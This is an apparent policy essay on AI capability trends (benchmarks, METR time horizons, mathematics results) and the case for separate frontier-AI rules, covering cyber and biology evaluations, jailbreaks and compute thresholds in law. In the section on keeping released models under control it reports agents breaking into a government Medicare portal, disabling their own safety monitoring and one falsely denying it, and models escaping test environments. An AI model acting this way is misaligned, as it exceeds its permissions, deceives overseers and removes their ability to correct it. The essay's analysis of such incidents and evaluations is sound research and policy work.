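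GPT-4 stands out as a jump. Its March 2023 version scored 126.2, against 113.0 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Epoch's data, no model passed it until almost a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. Progress since then has come in small steps. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose eleven times, by almost 20 points in total. The largest step was 3.2 points, and none was clearly bigger than the measurement error.

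According to Epoch AI, however, the best score has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the rate had really changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later scores. On three of four measures, the best fit was a separate straight line for each type of model. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

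The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for as heavily. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch also cautions that reinforcement learning and inference compute grew at the same time, so the data are not enough to determine which of them caused the acceleration. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Another analysis by Epoch AI puts the acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and Ho and colleagues found that their method for detecting accelerations often raised false alarms on synthetic data.

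Evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when METR included all developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew the published graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's large Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. The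 graph has so few points that it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper trend.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, as degrees do on a thermometer. AI has no such scale. An index can show that one model is better than another, and that recent gains are faster on that index, but a five-point gain near 130 may represent a quite different amount of improvement from a five-point gain near 160.

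### The length of tasks a model can finish

METR's time horizon is an attempt at a more tangible unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran 11 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 on the same set. For each model they fitted a curve that can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. It also hides variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always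 failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles have become steadily shorter:

| Published | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The second row comes from METR's (2026) revision of the task set. The third comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which gives the figure for the latest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal also reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

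This trend is smooth, but it passes levels that matter to employers, such as a full working day. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. The 131-day trend implied about seven and a half hours, which is within the very wide 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who follows the field closely and knew the trend, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. This was too low, as the best horizon had reached roughly 40 hours by November.

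The ten-step example helps explain how steady progress could produce such fast growth. A model with 95 per cent accuracy per step completes ten steps about 60 per cent of the time. If it halves its error rate, to 97.5 per cent accuracy, it can complete twenty steps about as often. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage, at least when errors are independent and the model does not go back to fix them. Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, at the pace of progress at the time, models would take another 14 months to reach 80 per cent success on tasks they could already complete 50 per cent of the time.

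Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ability could therefore be accelerating even if the doubling time stays constant. The trend itself appears robust. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of the human timings in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, although individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

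Results on ordinary work are much less impressive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from the benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80 per cent success was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare a reconstructed benchmark figure with two company figures that were collected differently, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to measurement alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard for an employee.

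METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. A future model that could learn a job from experience, as a new employee does, would have a better claim to differ in kind than one that doubled the time horizon again. The existing trend lines can't be used to predict when such a model will arrive.

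### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics offers a harder test of discontinuity, because an almost correct proof has little value. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991.

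A gradual gain in skill could produce this change, even though it looked sudden to a mathematician. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and one error ruins it. A model with 95 per cent accuracy per step succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, one with 98 per cent accuracy 13 per cent of the time, and one with 99 per cent accuracy 37 per cent of the time. The problems on OpenAI's list varied in difficulty, and the model made headway on about 9 per cent of them. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that had just become able to solve research problems, when a modest gain brings many within reach at once.

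Scores for public models also suggest an unbroken trend. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch's index, compared with 166 on the general index. If the two scales are comparable, that four-point difference is about what the general index gains in three or four months. In software engineering, the model scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A general leap in reasoning should have shown up in both fields. One would also expect reinforcement learning to work best in mathematics, because software can check a formal proof.

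The likelier explanation is therefore that a smooth trend crossed a useful level, but the evidence has a large gap because the manuscripts came from an unreleased model with no public score, which may be well above the trend. Anyone who followed the index could have predicted that models would get better at mathematics in 2026, but not that the local smoothing conjecture would be settled in October. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have the same limitation.

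### What counts as a generation

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, a new generation meant a new and much larger pretraining run, and the number in the name changed with it. Developers now make large gains between such runs, through post-training and by letting a model spend more inference compute on each answer. The names no longer track the size of the improvement, as scores from Epoch AI and Lee show:

| Comparison | What changed | Difference in index |
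|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | New, larger pretraining run | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Post-training on the same base model | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | Update under the same name | 4.3 |
| o3-pro and GPT-5 | New whole number | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Several point releases | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | New whole number | 4 |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later. Both belong to the same generation if generations are dated by pretraining runs, yet R1's gain over V3 equaled about half a year of progress at the current pace. By contrast, GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest pretraining effort when it came out in February 2025, but it scored 137.6, while o1, which was two months older, scored 142.7 thanks to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

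A model's performance also depends on how much compute it uses at inference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 analysis, put the model's time horizon at about 19 minutes without written reasoning, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. With reasoning and tools, the model handles tasks about a working week long. The two figures come from different tasks, and the lower one depends on assuming that the model would fail every long task, but the gap is still very large. A rule would have to specify which level of performance counts as the model's, and the same question affects legal tests based on training compute.

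A new release can also be cheaper instead of more capable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, although the version number rose only from 6 to 6.2.

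These gains between pretraining runs may not continue at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of total compute and developers could no longer expand it so cheaply. The November figures show no slowdown yet. If one comes, large pretraining runs might again produce the main advances.

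For now, a generation could begin when a developer starts a pretraining run, when it finishes one, when it releases a model, or when a model beats an earlier one by a stated margin. Only the developer knows the first two dates, and the third depends partly on marketing. Only the fourth measures ability, but on Epoch's index no record-setting release between o1 and Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by more than the uncertainty in the scores. Releases were clearly ahead only of older record-holders. GPT-5.2 Pro clearly beat GPT-5 Pro after two months, and o3 clearly beat o1 after four, but in both cases one of Google's Gemini models had set a record in between, so the improvement was spread over two releases.

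## Dangerous capabilities and the case for separate rules

Developers can forecast a new model's average performance fairly well, but not which tasks it will master. The best-known case for regulating the most advanced models separately rests on the possibility that some of these unpredicted skills will be dangerous. Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues made this case in 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

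### The argument of 2023

Put as a list, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some foundation models could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety.
2. These capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them.
3. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably keep it from causing harm.
4. Capabilities spread quickly, because developers publish models, rivals copy them and thieves may steal them.
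5. These models therefore need rules of their own, which apply from development onwards.

Anderljung and colleagues think governments can't count on developers to foresee every dangerous ability and deal with it before release. They also think safeguards may fail to limit the damage from an ability nobody foresaw. And because a capability may spread beyond the company that created it, the company may not be able to end the danger by withdrawing the model.

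The paper also explains why ordinary regulation would leave a gap. Many existing and proposed AI rules dealt with risky settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Such rules bind a power company that uses a model, but not a criminal who uses the same one, and nobody can list in advance everyone who will use a general-purpose model. The paper therefore proposes safety standards for frontier developers, duties to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Developers would have to assess dangerous capabilities before release, let outside experts examine the model, and base the release decision on the risk they found. Some stricter proposals, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next, apply only to frontier models.

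The paper gives four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. All except disinformation reappeared a few months later in the US order of October 2023.

### What "could possess" covers

*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. The word "could" matters because in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model in use yet seemed to have such capabilities, so a definition that required them would have covered nothing. Such a definition would also have been circular, because a duty to test for danger would have applied only to models already found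 to be dangerous.

The definition therefore depends on reasonable suspicion that a model has dangerous capabilities. A model can qualify while this is still uncertain, even if it later proves harmless. Since nobody could say which models would have such capabilities, the paper advised regulators to assume that any next-generation state-of-the-art model might, and suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify candidates.

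Some authors disliked this approach and preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, because a regulator could then decide who was covered without first estimating the danger. An appendix says that none of the definitions it discusses is fully satisfying.

The definition excludes narrow models, however dangerous they are. The paper mentions a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for toxic molecules. The paper excludes such systems because their makers intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws can hold them liable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws the boundary differently. It includes models that lead in a specialised field, as well as agents and robots built on them, and it treats a system's tools and permissions as part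 of what places it at the frontier. But it gives much the same reason for concern, which is that the risks are hard to anticipate fully or constrain in advance.

The 2023 definition is also broader than its name suggests. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* points out that the definition can cover a powerful model that was never at the cutting edge.

### Objections to the word "frontier"

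Some critics object to the term "frontier AI" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that the term is harmful and that people should reject it. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that people in American history used the idea of a frontier to justify seizing land and exploiting those who lived there, and that AI companies could use it to justify similar conduct. Ravindran and colleagues summarise a third complaint, that "frontier AI" is hype about a hypothetical danger.

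Scholars rarely used "frontier" to describe AI before companies and governments took up the word. Nerlich (2023) searched for articles that used "frontier artificial intelligence" and found three, the first by Chinese researchers in 2019. Nerlich also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, who complained that industry had set the agenda.

The complaint about the metaphor has some force, since "frontier" suggests a place that a country ought to reach first. But that is a reason to change the word, and the 2023 argument would work just as well under another name. According to LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Seger and others prefer "highly capable foundation models", partly because that phrase still applies to a model once better ones exist. Critics who call the danger hype are making a different objection, that the danger is not real, and there is now evidence on that.

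### Cyber operations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested on two kinds of exercise. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

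Those challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes many steps in a row. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

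A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress.

Other models improved as well. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10 per cent of vulnerabilities in tests by the security company XBOW, while GPT-5 had missed 40 per cent. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code, which outside attackers usually lack, than an earlier version did with it. XBOW found that Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws, especially in source code, but less good at exploiting them.

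All these tests are easier than a real attack on a careful target. AISI told the model what to do and gave it access to the network. The simulated companies had no staff defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has a way in. Such an attack could ruin a small business, but it would be far less severe than the catastrophic attack that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. The model's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most the tests allowed, so the tests did not find the limit of its ability.

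The same skill can protect people, since defenders can fix the flaws they find first. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that automated searches for flaws might end up helping defence more than attack. So a high score shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but the size of the risk also depends on who gets the model first and how quickly software owners install fixes.

### Biology

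The evidence in biology is weaker and harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The novices attempted a core set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Similar shares of the two groups completed the full set, 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without.

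This is better evidence than a written exam, because a model that answers exam questions about laboratory work may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. But only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate.

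The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Anthropic has two risk thresholds in this field, one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. These judgements do not contradict the trial, which tested older models and people with no training. They show that a leading developer now takes the risk seriously enough to act on it, but a company's judgement of its own product is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

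### AI research

The four examples from 2023 did not include skill at AI research, but LawAI notes that some taxonomies of critical capabilities include building new AI systems. The danger is indirect, because a model that speeds up research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner and leave governments less time to prepare.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this skill, the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent did the programming each time, which separates good judgment about what to try from the ability to write code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace was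 steady, models matched the best expert attempts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Still, *TasteVal* makes it hard to argue that models only carry out plans people give them.

This evidence shows that the first premise, once a forecast, now holds for cyber operations. Models also have the capability in AI research, but the harm there is still a prediction. In biology, nobody has shown that a model gives a novice much practical help.

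### How unexpected the new capabilities were

Anderljung and colleagues had identified the danger of AI hackers three years before they arrived, but the timing was still a surprise. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks a model could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. A government that had planned its defences on the November figure would have been badly behind within months. AISI could not tell whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump.

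This supports a weaker version of the premise than the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which relied partly on sudden jumps in ability that researchers have since disputed. An ability can still arrive earlier than anyone planned for, whether or not it appears suddenly. Legislators can list the most worrying capabilities in advance, even if they cannot predict when those capabilities will appear. However, LawAI notes that trying to name every critical capability could be futile, and that regulators may not know how to classify a model that poses a kind of danger they had not considered.

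Capabilities can also grow after release without any new training. The 2023 paper gives several examples, including prompting a model to reason step by step and giving it access to outside tools. More recently, Anthropic had teams of agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents found 21 flaws when they worked separately and 266 when they shared information and coordinated, according to Johnson. The coordinated search found more than twelve times as many flaws using about four times as many tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million). Testing a single agent would have revealed little of this improvement.

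An unexpected jump in capability may matter most in biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. That doubt is reasonable, because a test can only contain tasks that evaluators thought of, and helping with a novel weapon would involve something nobody has done before. Evaluators also have good reasons not to try the most relevant experiment. A pass therefore means that the model showed no sign of danger on the chosen tasks, which is weaker than evidence that it is safe.

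### Keeping a released model under control

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its testers found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests for every system they examined. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A seven-hour search will deter a casual user but probably not a determined group, and once someone publishes a working method, others can use it immediately.

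As *Frontier AI Regulation* describes, refusals have a deeper problem because the same output can be useful or harmful depending on facts unavailable to the model. A press officer and a propagandist may ask for the same paragraph, and a security engineer and a burglar may ask about the same flaw. Stricter filters therefore block more legitimate work. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases until its safeguards improved suggests that it did not think it had solved this problem.

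A model can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse it. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case in June, an agent broke into an Australian government portal that held Medicare data, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

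On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that come closer to the old worry about models that evade control. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company's suggestion that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish a job. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

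The nineteen cases cannot show that such behaviour is common, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and it is unclear how many millions of tasks the agents completed without trouble. But they do show that it occurs outside laboratory demonstrations built to provoke it, and that a developer may be unable to explain it afterwards. Johnson also mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models broke out of test environments and hacked into other systems. A law that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered those incidents.

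### How quickly capabilities spread

Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while using one cost far less. Many more people could therefore misuse a dangerous model than could build one, if they had access to it. Anderljung and colleagues collected five cases to show how quickly access could spread. The last column below adds who gained the capability in each case.

| Original model | What followed | Time | Who gained the capability |
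|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (images of faces) | Nvidia published the model | Immediate | Anyone |
| LLaMA (language) | Users leaked the weights | About 1 week | Anyone |
| ChatGPT (language) | Stanford's imitation, Alpaca | About 3 months | Anyone, but the copy was weaker |
| GPT-3 (language) | DeepMind's Gopher | About 7 months | One other large company |
| AlphaFold 2 (proteins) | OpenFold, an open copy | About 2 years | Anyone |

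The paper concedes that these cases are not necessarily typical, and some support its point better than others. Gopher gave a model better than GPT-3 to another well-funded laboratory, not to criminals. Alpaca cost less than $600 to train, but later research found that models trained this way did not match the original. LLaMA is the most worrying example because Meta tried to give only researchers access and lost control of the model within days.

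Better estimates now exist of how far open-weight models trail the best models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months on its capabilities index. In December 2025 AISI's trends report put the gap at four to eight months. The estimates differ partly because researchers choose different tests, and open models may do better on well-known benchmarks than on new ones. Both figures are a year old, but the best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026.

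A lag of a few months can make a large difference when progress is fast. If open-weight models trail in cyber operations by as much as they do in general, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks about 64 per cent as long. For a model eight months behind, the figure is about 31 per cent. With lags of three to eight months, an open-weight model would match April's Mythos Preview between July and December 2026.

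### Cheaper models that can already hack

XBOW's research suggests that the focus on the most advanced models may be misplaced. XBOW found that a "middle class" of cheaper models now performs very well at many hacking tasks. Johnson lists Anthropic's Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says these models have become good enough to be useful but have not caught up with the leaders.

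Their advantage is price. Suppose a leading model breaks into a given system 70 per cent of the time, while a model at a tenth of the price succeeds 20 per cent of the time. An attacker can make ten attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the better model. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If the cheaper model succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, that chance would be less than 10 per cent. Ziegler says that half a year earlier an open-source model on a long task "would just get lost", which may be why repetition did not help then.

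The calculation makes the cheaper model look better than it is, because a failed attempt in a test costs only money, whereas on a well-defended network it may trigger an alarm and end the attack. Repeated attempts work best for tasks an attacker can do in private, such as searching a downloaded program for flaws. Leading models also remain better at individual tasks.

The stronger reply is that tests of frontier models can show which abilities many more people will have a few months later. The abilities that now worry researchers in cheaper models appeared first in expensive ones, and GPT-5.5, which XBOW found to be one of the best models it had tested, counted as only near the frontier by August 2026. If Anthropic keeps a model like Mythos Preview from general release, defenders have a few months to fix the flaws it can find before similar models are widely available.

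This supports early testing more than it supports a law limited to the frontier. LawAI warns that such a law would not cover harmful capabilities that are no longer at the frontier. The 2023 definition avoids this gap in principle, because it depends on whether a model could be dangerous, not on how it ranks. But the paper's practical advice was to look for candidates among state-of-the-art models, which would probably have missed GLM-5.2. The paper did predict that regulators would refine this method once they knew which models were dangerous, by identifying training runs likely to produce the same capabilities.

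Even a better method would come too late for open-weight models already released, because nobody can recall them. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges this limit to its approach and suggests that, if millions of people could afford to create dangerous models, governments might do better to regulate their use and strengthen defences. That advice becomes more relevant as the cost of any given capability keeps falling. In response to Mythos Preview, AISI recommended some ordinary defences: regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. These help whether or not an attacker uses an AI model.

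### Present harms and the case for separate rules

Other critics accept that advanced models may become dangerous but think laws about them have the wrong priority. In a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accused AI companies of using dubious research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while real harms went unaddressed. An editorial in the journal Nature made a similar argument that year, complaining that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Müller and Spielkamp are milder in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the organisation AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that talk of AI as humanity's saviour or destroyer leaves out who is responsible.

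*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this objection with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In one experiment, those headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A larger experiment found no such effect. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

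The headline experiment is good evidence about readers, but the critics were mostly worried about regulators. Parliaments find it harder to legislate on two problems at once than people do to worry about both, and the experiment cannot measure how officials divide their time or budgets.

A better answer to critics is that the 2023 argument for frontier rules does not depend on human extinction. A criminal who uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers poses a severe and familiar risk to public safety. After the tests of Mythos Preview and the Medicare breach, critics can no longer call all such scenarios imaginary. Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI, and that frontier rules would complement that work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking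 ahead, but only as far as people can reasonably understand with what they now know about AI and society. Autonomous hacking is well within that limit. The more speculative dangers may not be, so the case for rules about them is weaker.

The objection still has some force where frontier rules would take the place of other AI rules. A law on severe risks does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased screening program, and a government that passes only that law has not regulated AI in general.

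Separate rules also have drawbacks, and the 2023 paper lists several. They could slow useful innovation, and licences could concentrate power in the few companies that obtain them. Governments might abuse the power to block a model, and developers might move to countries with looser rules. Regulators might also come to depend on the companies they supervise, because those companies employ most of the experts. The paper recommends involving academics and civil society to limit the companies' influence. So far the dependence is considerable, since OpenAI decides which incidents to disclose and Anthropic judges whether its own models have crossed its thresholds. Cyber operations are a partial exception, because AISI and XBOW can run their own tests. In the United States, the June 2026 order gives the NSA a formal role in such testing, but only for developers that choose to cooperate.

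## Training compute as the legal test

Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators in 2023 to look for dangerous models among those trained with a very large amount of compute. Lawmakers have since turned that advice into thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in the United States and South Korea and 10^25 FLOP in Europe. The tenfold difference mattered a good deal at first because GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That put it above the European threshold, while no model then known reached the American one.

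### The laws and their numbers

The first compute test came in the US executive order of October 2023. Its interim definition applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Including integer operations closes a small gap, since chips can do some of the work in whole-number arithmetic. The interim definition still applied when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

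Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the original threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, returned to the earlier American threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the California Department of Technology. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also required a compute cost of at least $100 million and had a separate test for distilled models. The final text dropped both and followed California, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules. New York's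 governor signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in March 2026. Illinois SB 315 also uses 10^26. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three state laws in June 2026, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed it as enacted in October.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people, so compute alone does not bring a system under the Korean safety duties. The act refers to AI systems, whereas the American laws refer to models.

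| Law | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for biological sequence models | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Above 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Amended March 2026, takes effect January 2027 |
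| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Enacted 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further conditions | In force |
| US FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Bill |

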